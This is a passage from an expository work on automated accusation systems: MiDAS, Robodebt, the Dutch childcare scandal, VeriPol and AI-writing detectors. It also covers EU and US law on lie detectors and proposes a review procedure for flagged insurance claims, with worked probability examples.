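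Lai and Tan's experiment collected about 800 judgements of genuine reviews for each display, although each participant made several of them. Guo and colleagues were able to reanalyse the data, so a first estimate of how highlighted words affect false accusations may only require recounting the existing data.

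## What automated accusations have done to trust in institutions

In the experiments described so far, participants judged statements by strangers they never dealt with again. Real accusations come from insurers, benefit offices, police forces and universities, which the accused may depend on for years. Since 2013, several public bodies have used software to accuse thousands of people, and official reviews have counted many of the mistakes.

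### Why people judge institutions by their procedures

People trust a friend because they know her character and how she has behaved, but an unemployed worker can't know a benefits agency this way. Its staff are strangers, and he can't take his claim to another agency. He can rarely tell whether the agency decides other people's cases correctly, but he can see how it treats him.

The psychologist Tom Tyler's work on procedural justice holds that people accept an authority more readily, even when they lose, if it hears their side, applies its rules evenly, treats them with respect and seems to want a fair result. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, and about half of them again a year later. Among those who had dealt with either in the meantime, views of these institutions depended more on how fair the procedure seemed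 than on the outcome. Existing trust may explain part of this link, because someone who already trusts the police may remember the same encounter as fairer.

An experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, also from 1990, avoids that problem. The researchers set students a work target and randomly chose who could comment beforehand, who could comment only afterwards, and who could not comment at all. Students who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest. But those who commented when it was too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

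Being heard has some value in itself, but an institution could exploit this by holding hearings that change nothing. Its trustworthiness also depends on whether it finds and reverses its mistakes, including those that affected people who never complained.

In the first three cases below, from Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, automated systems inferred dishonesty or debt from records, such as wages reported by employers. None of these cases involved a lie detector. The Spanish police system and the university software judged text.

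### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had obtained them by fraud. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and also decided cases dating back to 2007.

One of its mistakes was to average a worker's earnings over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Spread evenly over 13 weeks, that comes to $500 a week, so she seems to have been working in weeks when she truthfully reported no earnings. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

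The state's final review covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

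About 44,000 fraud findings were wrong by the agency's own account. If the findings it upheld were correct, 15% of the computer's fraud findings were right, compared with 56% of those where an investigator took part. Investigators may have improved accuracy, but they may also have received different kinds of cases, and they still let many mistakes through.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the better-known figure of 93%, which came from an earlier review of only some of the cases. In a letter to the state's auditors, the agency's director, Julia Dale (2023), still used the 93% figure and blamed the old system for many of the agency's problems. The 85% figure is a better estimate because it covers all the computer-decided cases that nobody had appealed.

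A reversal doesn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud, so MiDAS had treated honest errors as lies. An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), put more weight on the averaging, which had played a part in 72% of the reversals up to then. The agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many were slow to do. Some reversals therefore reflect missing evidence rather than proven innocence, but the agency had imposed the penalties without that evidence.

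Appeals did little to expose the problem, because people appealed in only about 7% of cases. Some may not have known what to appeal against. A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). FOX 17 had also reported on innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for a review of every automated finding.

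The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and began refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people it had wrongly accused.

### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt made the averaging mistake on a national scale. It took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. If the result was higher than the income the recipient had reported, the system calculated a debt. The recipient then had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

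Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that some people never answered the Robodebt letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Officials were supposed to use markers to identify certain vulnerable people, who would then be excluded or given more help, but they applied the markers inconsistently, and the markers often lapsed. Debt collectors played a large part. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) describes how the government recovered money through collectors' demands and by taking it from people's tax refunds.

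A Senate inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. These totals do not show how many of the recipients had been overpaid by some other amount.

Robodebt accused people of owing money rather than of lying, but the difference may not have mattered much to someone who had reported her income honestly. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the official inquiry's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and made many people "feel like criminals".

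Individual appeals worked better under Robodebt than in Michigan, but a successful appeal changed only the decision about that recipient. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, and the government kept using it against other people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme notes that there was heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, three years before the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone.

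In 2020 the government decided to cancel the averaged debts and agreed to settle a class action, which led to payments of about $112 million in 2022. Two members of the class challenged the settlement in 2024. SBS News reports that the settlement did not account for information the Royal Commission later uncovered. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement, under which the government will pay another $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That averages $3,800 for each of the about 125,000 registered claimants.

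Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, over three times what it had tried to collect from the 381,000 people. Claimants can expect the first payments before the end of 2026. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the money will not count as income for people still on benefits. Otherwise, compensation for a wrong debt could have reduced their next benefit payment.

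In a sealed chapter, the inquiry had also recommended investigations of politicians and public servants. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the government released the chapter nearly two and a half years later, after all those investigations had ended.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff would check. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how non-Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and how the official who reviewed a high-scoring application did not learn why the model had selected it.

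After a check, a parent who could not document a small part of her own contribution to the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. If officials also decided that she had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, they refused her a payment plan.

The software was only partly to blame. Some of the best-known cases began when an anti-fraud team became suspicious of a childminding agency and stopped payments to the parents who used it. Officials demanded full repayment because of how they read the law, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. Even with a more accurate risk model, parents would have faced the same penalty for a missing receipt.

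In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, but a lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament later showed how far the problem reached. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee held ministers, officials, parliament and the courts responsible in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021.

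Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more. It promised each of them at least €30,000 and was still processing their cases in 2025. These figures include parents whom no algorithm selected, so they don't measure the model's mistakes.

### What carries over from records to statements

Evidence can usually settle a dispute about records. Weekly payslips can show when the woman in Michigan was working, and a reviewer who finds the averaging mistake in one file can search for it in all the others. A lie detector's flag can't be checked this way, because no document shows what the speaker believed. The detector's mistakes may also have many different causes, so correcting one may not correct the rest.

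MiDAS's 15% precision came from a bad calculation and from treating overpayments as fraud, so it can't be used to estimate how often a detector that analyzes speech or text would be right.

The way institutions behaved after the software produced a result does carry over. They put the burden of proof on the accused, treated silence as a reason to collect, and did not check whether the mistakes found in successful appeals had affected other people. An insurer with a lie detector could do the same, and its customers would find it harder to object because they would have no calculation to dispute. The errors in these cases took years to correct, even though they were the easier kind to correct.

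### VeriPol and Spanish robbery reports

Spain's National Police introduced VeriPol in 2018 to estimate how likely it was that a reported robbery had been invented, based on the text of the report. People sometimes invent a robbery to claim insurance for a phone. Of the five systems, VeriPol is the only one built to detect false statements.

In *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports*, Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2018) trained VeriPol on 1,122 reports from 2015. A single experienced officer had labelled 534 of them true and 588 false over two years. The set excluded many reports that were hard to classify. The software matched the officer's labels 91.5% of the time. Two other officers classified 659 of the reports and matched the labels 76% and 73% of the time, and one of them judged 61% of the reports labelled true to be false. These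 figures measure agreement with one officer on the clearer cases, so they probably overstate how well VeriPol would recognise lies in everyday police work.

The system rated a report as more likely to be false if it mentioned a lawyer, insurance, a helmet or an attack from behind, and more likely to be true if it mentioned a number plate, a neighbour or the robber's beard. An honest victim could therefore get a high score, because someone robbed from behind by a man in a motorcycle helmet might mention both of those details and couldn't describe his beard.

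VeriPol flagged 52 of the 534 true reports as false, or nearly 10%. (AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* gives 5%, which does not match the study's counts.) The share of all reports that are false is uncertain. Police had proved only 3.98% of the 2015 robbery reports false, but Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues thought the real share could be much higher, because more than 80% of cases remained open and the most successful police department had found about 57% of its reports false. About 93% of VeriPol's flags would be correct if 57% of reports were false, but only 28% would be if the share were 3.98%.

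Officers decided what to do with a high score. In a pilot in Murcia and Málaga in June 2017, more than 80% of the people they questioned after a high score confessed to making a false report. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the software's precision, since some liars may not have confessed. But people sometimes confess falsely, especially to a police officer who already seems certain they are guilty. Those who did not confess may have included real robbery victims, and the study does not establish how many.

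During the pilot, police also closed 31 cases in Murcia, compared with an average of 3.33 in June of earlier years. The increase was not all due to VeriPol, because two visiting specialists supervised the work in each area and officers ran the software on all of that year's open robbery cases as well as the new ones.

A source at the interior ministry told AlgorithmWatch that once VeriPol was in general use, police classified a complaint as false only if the complainant admitted it was. This was a safeguard against accusing people on a score alone, but it also hid the system's mistakes. A false confession would count as a success, and an honest victim who was interrogated without confessing would not appear in the figures. In 2019, police ran 49,702 complaints through VeriPol and opened 2,338 cases for simulating a crime.

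An officer told AlgorithmWatch that police write down what they have understood of a complaint in their own words, and part of the VeriPol training taught them to write in a way the software could process. A victim's score could therefore depend on which officer wrote the report.

It is not known how many honest people came under suspicion. In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, Martínez Garay (2025) presents a University of Valencia assessment of three systems used by Spanish police and prisons, and calls VeriPol the least transparent of them. The researchers suspected that VeriPol might disadvantage people who speak Spanish less well or use a regional variety, but they had no data to test this. The news organisation Civio reports in *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025) that it asked for technical details in 2023, won its case before the transparency council,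 and then received links to press releases.

The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024 because, according to the interior ministry, its results were not valid in court. There seems to have been no compensation and no official review of past cases, whereas Michigan did count its mistakes.

### AI-writing detectors and students

AI-writing detectors estimate whether a language model produced a text. A flag implies that the student lied about writing the essay, not that the essay's claims are false. As with lie detection, the score comes from features of the text, and an honest student may have no record that proves she wrote it.

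Washington State University cancelled its subscription to Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Vice provost Bill Davis (2026) explained the decision to instructors in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, noting that the university had run 148,547 pieces of work through the detector in one term. Turnitin says the detector flags 1% to 2% of human writing, and even 1% would mean about 1,485 mistaken flags if students had written all of the work themselves. The number would be somewhat lower if some students had used AI, and higher if, as other studies suggest, the detector's error rate is higher than the company claims.

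The university's hearing boards found the student "not responsible" in 33% of the AI cases they heard between 2023 and 2025, because the instructor had submitted the detector's result without supporting evidence. This is the closest thing to an official count of failed accusations in this field, but it does not show how many of the students were innocent and excludes those who accepted a penalty without a hearing.

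The detector's report also went to the instructor but not the student, so the student could not raise a problem before someone accused her. An accused student quoted by Dataconomy said the university wanted their search history, and that people comply because they might otherwise have to pay to retake a unit. Turnitin warns against using its result as the only basis for action against a student.

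Academic Jobs reports that Australian Catholic University flagged nearly 6,000 students for alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them in connection with AI. Some of those suspicions were justified, so the figure doesn't measure how many students were falsely accused.

Several universities have dropped AI-writing detection. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), by the British higher education think tank HEPI, lists Waterloo, which stopped in September 2025, citing unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations, and Curtin, which stopped in January 2026. The University of Cape Town decided to switch off Turnitin's detector in 2025. HEPI is particularly worried about international students, who make up 24% of students in the UK.

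Others have kept it under conditions. The University at Buffalo, where students protested, told Government Technology that instructors must have additional evidence before the university will find against a student. Some departures also have causes other than false accusations. Southampton is leaving Turnitin after the 2026–27 academic year because of fears that the company might train AI on students' work, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026).

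### How much trust was lost

Very little of the evidence measures trust directly. The official reviews counted debts, reversals and refunds, and none of the figures above compares people's trust before and after an accusation.

There is a great deal of testimony about Robodebt. In SBS News' *'We're not bad people'*, a woman caught up in the scheme says of the agency that pays Australian benefits, "I certainly didn't feel like I could turn to Centrelink for help". If many people felt this way, some of them probably went without money they were entitled to. But one woman's account can't show how many people stopped claiming, or for how long.

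The evidence about students is similar. Davis writes of "growing distress and anger" and says false positives damage students' trust. This information comes from the people who run the hearing boards, who see the students with the most reason to be angry. Daily Maverick's *Turning off AI detection software is the right call for SA universities* (2025) describes students living in constant fear, but it is an opinion piece, not a survey.

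Regular surveys in the Netherlands recorded a steep fall in trust in parliament between 2020 and 2022. The childcare benefits scandal may well have contributed. However, trust had risen to an unusually high level early in the pandemic, and the fall also coincided with disputes over lockdowns and a very long attempt to form a new government, so the surveys can't isolate the scandal's effect.

In Spain, the best measurements of trust concern police officers. *Applications of Data Science in Policing*, by Liberatore, Quijano-Sánchez and Camacho-Collados, reports a survey of 21 officers who took part in the VeriPol pilot. All 21 thought VeriPol could be useful, and 18 gave the highest possible answer when asked whether they would use it regularly. Five years later, police ran 3,762 complaints through it, down more than 90% from 2019. In the meantime, officers interviewed by AlgorithmWatch had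 complained of poor training, and some found the system hardly accurate. The decline suggests that enthusiasm among a few volunteers during a pilot is a poor guide to whether a police force will trust a system. No one has yet measured trust among the people who reported robberies.

Institutions could learn more from records they already hold. A benefits agency could compare later claims by people it had wrongly accused with those of similar people whose cases fell just short of its threshold. If the wrongly accused claimed less often when out of work, that would be evidence that they were avoiding the agency. Universities would be even simpler to study because they are dropping detectors at different times. Researchers could survey students before and after each change and compare them with students at universities that kept their detectors.

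### Machine-made suspicion in policing

Recent criticism of AI in American policing raises the same problem of accusations that people can't answer. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) uses "synthetic suspicion" to describe cases in which AI supplies the justification for a police action. None of his examples involves lie detection. In one, the US Border Patrol has used software to pick out "suspicious" driving patterns from number-plate records and had officers stop the drivers.

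An immigration officer testified that a raid had followed a lead from a tool that scores how likely people are to be at an address. He did not know what data the lead was based on. A member of Congress has said that, according to immigration officials, an officer may disregard a birth certificate if a face-recognition app indicates that the person is not a citizen. If that account is accurate, officers may trust the app over evidence that should correct it.

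Laperruque's most important point for institutional trust is that police sometimes conceal the software that prompted a stop by giving another reason for it, a practice called parallel construction. A driver who is told the reason was a broken tail light can dispute that but not the software's score, and a court can't discover how often the scores are wrong. An airport would create the same problem if it searched travellers because of a lie detector but told them the search was random.

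His article relies on individual cases and gives no error rates. One could reply that police officers have always acted on hunches, which leave no record, whereas software can log every score and what followed. An outside auditor could learn more from such a log than from an officer's memory, but only if the police disclose it.

### The damage done by undetected fraud

Institutions also lose trust if they let people cheat. Procedural justice includes applying the rules evenly, and a claimant who reports every dollar has reason to resent an agency that pays those who don't. A student who writes her own essays has similar reason for resentment if she gets a lower grade than someone who submitted a chatbot's work. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues add that false robbery reports waste police time and distort the crime figures that officials use to decide where to send officers.

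There is good evidence of the cost in Michigan. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that the agency that had run MiDAS paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, some of it to people in prison. That is more than ten times what the agency set out to refund after its review of fraud findings.

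The audit measured money, not trust, so it supports only the first half of the argument. Comparing the sums also leaves out who bears the loss. Taxpayers share the cost of an ineligible payment, while a false fraud finding can cost one unemployed person tens of thousands of dollars. The agency was still making both kinds of mistake during the pandemic. According to Dale's letter, the agency arranged to waive more than half a billion dollars in overpayments for innocent people whom it had told to repay.

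An agency can get better at detecting fraud without having software make more accusations. If prison records show that a claimant was in a cell when he said he was available for work, he can answer that the agency has confused him with someone of the same name. In August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began requiring trained staff to make every fraud finding. By the end of 2023, its campaign against fraud had led to charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and the recovery of more than $90 million, according to the agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

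## Handling a flagged statement, from flag to appeal

The agencies behind MiDAS and Robodebt acted on the software's output and left people to disprove it afterwards. An institution that uses a lie detector can instead check a flag before accusing anyone. The law already requires parts of such a procedure, but the rules differ between the EU and the US, and many of them don't cover a driver making an ordinary motor insurance claim.

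### Lie detectors under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, has no general ban on lie detectors. Its *Annex III* lists high-risk uses, including "polygraphs or similar tools" used by the police or by migration, asylum and border authorities. The list does not authorise these tools, which can be used only if other EU or national law permits them.

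Examples from the European Commission's AI Act service desk show how broad the term "similar tools" is. It covers a system that analyses a traveller's words and behaviour and gives the border guard a "supplementary credibility indicator", even though the guard leads the interview. Software that only transcribes the interview is not covered. Software that marks word-for-word differences between a person's statements can also fall outside the high-risk rules, as long as it does not label those differences as credibility concerns.

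Annex III also covers AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits. For insurance, it lists only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a text-based check of a motor claim is probably not high-risk. A detector that uses the claimant's face or voice might be high-risk, because Annex III lists emotion recognition separately and the Act defines it to include inferring intentions from biometric data.

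Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that used AI to score its staff's faces for signs of fear would probably break this rule. A supplier might argue that its product infers deception, which is not an emotion, and the wording gives that argument some support. The ban probably does not cover detectors that analyse only text.

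Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and reject the system's output. Under Article 26, the institution using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch.

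Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most Annex III systems. It applies when a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed human oversight and the other high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore introduce a detector in November 2027 and have more than two and a half years to comply.

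The amendment left Annex III and Article 86 unchanged, and its preamble describes no change to the emotion ban or the articles on oversight. The right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems that are high-risk under rules that start in December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet.

### Automated decisions and data protection

If the driver's insurer is in the EU, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may give her more protection. Article 22, as it stood in 2023, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention,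 give her view and contest the decision. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so an insurer should check the current text.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has twice ruled on companies that calculate scores for others to use. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, withheld the factors behind it and their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

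The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't have the information.

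The same reasoning could apply to lie detectors. If handlers refuse nearly every claim that a supplier's software flags, a court might treat the flag as the decision, even if the insurer promises human review. SCHUFA was about credit scores, so the court did not have to decide this.

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. It must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A language model's plausible rationale could fail this standard if it does not show how the score was produced. MLex (2025) reports that if a company considers the information a trade secret,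 it must tell an authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

### Employees and courts in the United States

The clearest American limits protect employees rather than customers. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from using lie detectors on staff or job applicants. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A*, voice stress analysis counts as a lie detector even if it gives no opinion on honesty, so an employer can't avoid the law by calling it a risk assessment. Government employers are exempt, so the Act does not protect the Pentagon's staff. The definition of a lie detector excludes written and oral "honesty" tests, even machine-scored ones, and it is unclear how it applies to software that analyses an employee's written statement.

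Private employers may still use a polygraph, but no other lie detector, in a few situations, such as investigating missing property. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart C* requires written notice, normally at least 48 hours ahead, and a chance to review every question before the test. Before dismissing or disciplining an employee, the employer must have "additional supporting evidence", interview the employee again about the results, and hand over the examiner's written conclusions and the charts.

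Under the US Code's *Restrictions on use of exemptions*, the evidence that justified the test can also serve as the required supporting evidence. If an employer could already show that a worker had access to the missing property and was under reasonable suspicion, it needs no new evidence after a failed test. An admission during the test also counts, which gives the examiner a reason to press for one.

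The leading case on polygraphs in court is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). An Air Force examiner found no deception when Edward Scheffer, an airman, denied using drugs, but a urine test showed methamphetamine. Scheffer wanted to use the polygraph result in his defence, but a military rule excluded it. The court upheld the rule because there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable". It cited accuracy estimates ranging from little better than a coin toss to about 87%.

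The ruling lets jurisdictions exclude polygraph evidence but does not require them to, and New Mexico generally admitted it at the time. Four justices, short of a majority, also wanted to preserve the jury's role in judging credibility and thought jurors might give too much weight to a polygraph examiner's opinion.

Scheffer argued that the government must consider polygraphs reliable because it used them so often. The court replied that the government mostly used them to screen staff, where the consequences are less severe than in a criminal trial. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 262* suggests that prosecutors should argue that polygraph results mislead juries.

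Neither the 1988 Act nor *Scheffer* helps an American driver whose insurer runs her claim through a detector. She would have to rely on other law, such as state rules on fair claims handling.

### A procedure for flagged claims

An insurer that wants to use a detector could follow these steps:

1. Decide whether any use of the detector is justified.
2. Have the handler record her own view of the claim before she sees the result.
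3. Show the result with its precision at the local base rate.
4. Look for evidence that does not depend on the detector.
5. Tell the customer what the problem is and hear her answer.
6. Refuse the claim only if the evidence would be sufficient without the flag.
7. Give written reasons.
8. Allow an appeal to someone who has not seen the score.
9. Log the outcomes, and stop if errors exceed a limit set in advance.

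This is a proposal, and none of the experiments described so far tested it as a whole. The evidence for the individual steps varies.

**Deciding whether to use the detector.** The insurer should compare checking the claims the detector flags with making the same checks on claims picked at random. If 5% of all claims are lies, about 8% of those flagged by the example detector will be lies, and the insurer may well decide that this improvement is not worth paying for.

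Recording handlers' views before they see the detector's result is useful because it shows how often the detector changes their minds, and in which direction. However, judging first did not reliably improve final verdicts in the experiments by Agudo and colleagues.

To show the flag's precision, the screen could read, "Of 100 customers flagged like this one, about 8 are lying." Lai and Tan's results support using a count rather than a percentage, but their study did not test precision figures, so the insurer should try the wording on its own handlers.

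Looking for independent evidence is the step with the best support, although the cases where checkable reasons helped involved other kinds of task. The handler should also look for evidence in the customer's favour, and the insurer should set a deadline for the inquiry.

**Hearing the customer.** The 1990 experiment with students supports this step on grounds of fairness, but it did not measure whether hearing people makes decisions more accurate. The insurer should give the customer a specific point to answer and tell her that software selected her claim. It should not treat her silence as an admission.

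**Ignoring the flag when refusing.** The handler should ask herself whether she would refuse the claim if there were no flag. This test is stricter than the American polygraph rules, which let a failed test decide a close case without any new evidence. The stricter test follows from the low precision of flags, but whether handlers can ignore a flag they have seen is untested here.

A refusal letter should state the evidence for the decision and the detector's part in the process. EU law may require these written reasons, and the person refused needs them to appeal. Their effect on the accuracy of decisions is untested here.

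**Appealing to someone who has not seen the score.** In experiments by Agudo and colleagues, wrong assessments influenced participants. A reviewer who has not seen the score should escape that influence, though the experiments did not involve appeals. Someone must first remove the score, and remarks such as "high risk", from the file. The reviewer may still guess that the software flagged the claim, so the insurer could include refusals that began without a flag among the reviewer's cases.

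### One flagged claim

In the earlier example, the driver gave a true account of a crash on 9 June but attached an invoice for a previous repair. Suppose the insurer uses the example detector and has a base rate of 5%. The handler reads the statement and records that she would pay the claim. She then sees the flag and a note that about 8 in 100 flagged customers are lying.

She opens the invoice and finds that it is dated 4 June. Suppose that 20% of false claims come with a document that contradicts them, and that 2% of honest claims do too because of mix-ups and typing errors. A contradiction is then ten times as common among false claims, so it multiplies the odds of lying by ten:

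(1.72 / 19) × 10 ≈ 0.90

This corresponds to a probability of about 47%. The invoice raises suspicion far more than the flag did, but 47% is still far below the 91% needed for a refusal if a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed lie.

The handler therefore writes to the driver: "Your invoice is dated 4 June, five days before the accident. Can you explain this or send us another?" She also asks the garage about the repair. The table shows what she could conclude from its answer, again with invented percentages for customers whose invoice contradicts their claim:

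| Garage's answer | If the customer is honest | If the customer is lying | Chance that she is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms a repair after the accident | 90% | 3% | 3% |
| Gives no clear answer | 9% | 37% | 79% |
| Has no record of such a repair | 1% | 60% | 98% |

The driver sends the invoice of 11 June, the garage confirms the repair, and the insurer pays. The chance that she is lying is now lower than it was before the detector flagged her.

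If the garage had no record of the repair, the insurer could refuse the claim. Even without the flag, the chance of a lie would be about 97%, so the refusal would not depend on the detector. If the garage gave no clear answer, the handler could keep investigating until the deadline but would then have to pay, even though about four in five such customers would be lying.

This calculation works only if the flag, the invoice and the garage's answer are independent. A detector that reads only the statement probably meets this condition. If the insurer used a language model that had also read the invoice, the flag might already reflect the wrong date, and the handler would count that error twice.

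### Costs in time and missed lies

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 such claims a year, 500 of them false. Checking a claim's documents takes 20 minutes. Handlers contact the customer and the garage only if they find a contradiction, and refuse the claim only if the garage has no record of the repair. With the same invented rates, the results depend on how the insurer chooses which claims to check:

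| | Claims checked | Hours spent on documents | False claims refused | Honest claims refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the detector flags | 4,875 | 1,625 | 48 | 1 |
| The same number at random | 4,875 | 1,625 | 29 | 1 |
| Every claim | 10,000 | 3,333 | 60 | 2 |

With the detector, the procedure stops 48 of the 500 false claims and pays the other 452. Refusing every flagged claim would stop 404 false claims, but would also turn away 4,471 honest customers. Checking every claim in this way would stop only 60 false claims, so most of the missed lies are due to the check rather than the detector.

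Handlers would find contradictions in about 170 of the flagged claims. If each of these claims takes another two hours, the total rises by 340 hours to nearly 2,000. About 89 honest customers would receive a letter and wait longer for their money, while the other flagged honest customers would probably never notice.

The detector finds 19 more false claims than a random selection of the same size would. If the average false claim is worth £1,500, finding them saves the insurer £28,500 a year, from which it must pay for the software, testing and monitoring. The insurer could also write a simple program that compares invoice dates with accident dates on all 10,000 claims, which would find many of the same contradictions without judging anyone's honesty.

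Some institutions cannot run these checks. A border guard cannot wait three weeks for a garage to reply, and often no document would show what a traveller intends to do. If nothing turns up in the time available, the procedure ends without an accusation, and some liars will get through.

### Signs that the procedure is failing

The easiest warning sign to spot is handlers agreeing with nearly every flag. In this example, at most 404 of the 4,875 flagged claims are false. If handlers refused 30% of the flagged claims, or about 1,463, at least 1,059 of the refused customers would be honest. The insurer can calculate this from the totals without knowing which customers lied.

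The insurer also needs to keep checking whether handlers reject mistaken flags more often than correct ones, because a low rate of agreement doesn't prove that the procedure works.

If handlers' first views increasingly match the detector's results, some may be looking at the score early or filling in the record after seeing it. Timestamps would help to show this. Refusal letters that cite vague wording or a lack of detail, but no fact the customer could dispute, suggest that handlers have stopped looking for independent evidence.

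Withdrawn claims can also hide mistakes. The insurer should record them as unresolved rather than as fraud prevented, and ask a random sample of these customers why they withdrew. If appeals never succeed, either the refusals are right or the reviewers are not checking them properly. The insurer can find out which by giving reviewers test files that contain a known mistake.

A model can also get worse over time because the data it receives have changed, even if everyone does their job the same way. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem, called concept drift, in software that forecasts reoffending. It could happen to a lie detector if customers started writing their statements with chatbots. The example detector flags about 49% of claims at first, so if that rose to 60%, the insurer should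 pause and find out why.

### When to stop

The insurer should set its limit on wrong refusals before using the detector, when nobody yet has decisions to defend. At the ten-to-one cost ratio, no more than about 1 in 11 refusals should be wrong. The insurer in the example makes about 50 refusals a year, so an independent reviewer could re-examine all of them. Relying on appeals to find the wrong ones would not be enough, because few people may appeal, as in Michigan.

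With so few cases, the number of mistakes found depends partly on chance. Suppose the insurer stops the procedure if the reviewer finds three or more mistakes in 50 refusals. If 2% of refusals are wrong, this rule would stop a sound procedure in about 8% of years. If 1 in 11 is wrong, it would stop the procedure in about 84% of years. A limit of four mistakes would stop the sound procedure in only about 2% of years, but would let the worse one continue in about a third of years.

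This rule covers only wrongful refusals. The insurer also needs limits on how long honest customers wait and on how much the share of honest customers flagged differs between groups. It has to keep investigating a random sample of all claims, including those the detector passed, to estimate these waits and differences and how many lies go undetected.

Switching off the detector doesn't help people whose claims the insurer has already refused. The insurer should reopen every refusal since the last satisfactory review, even if the customer didn't appeal, and decide each claim again without the detector's score.
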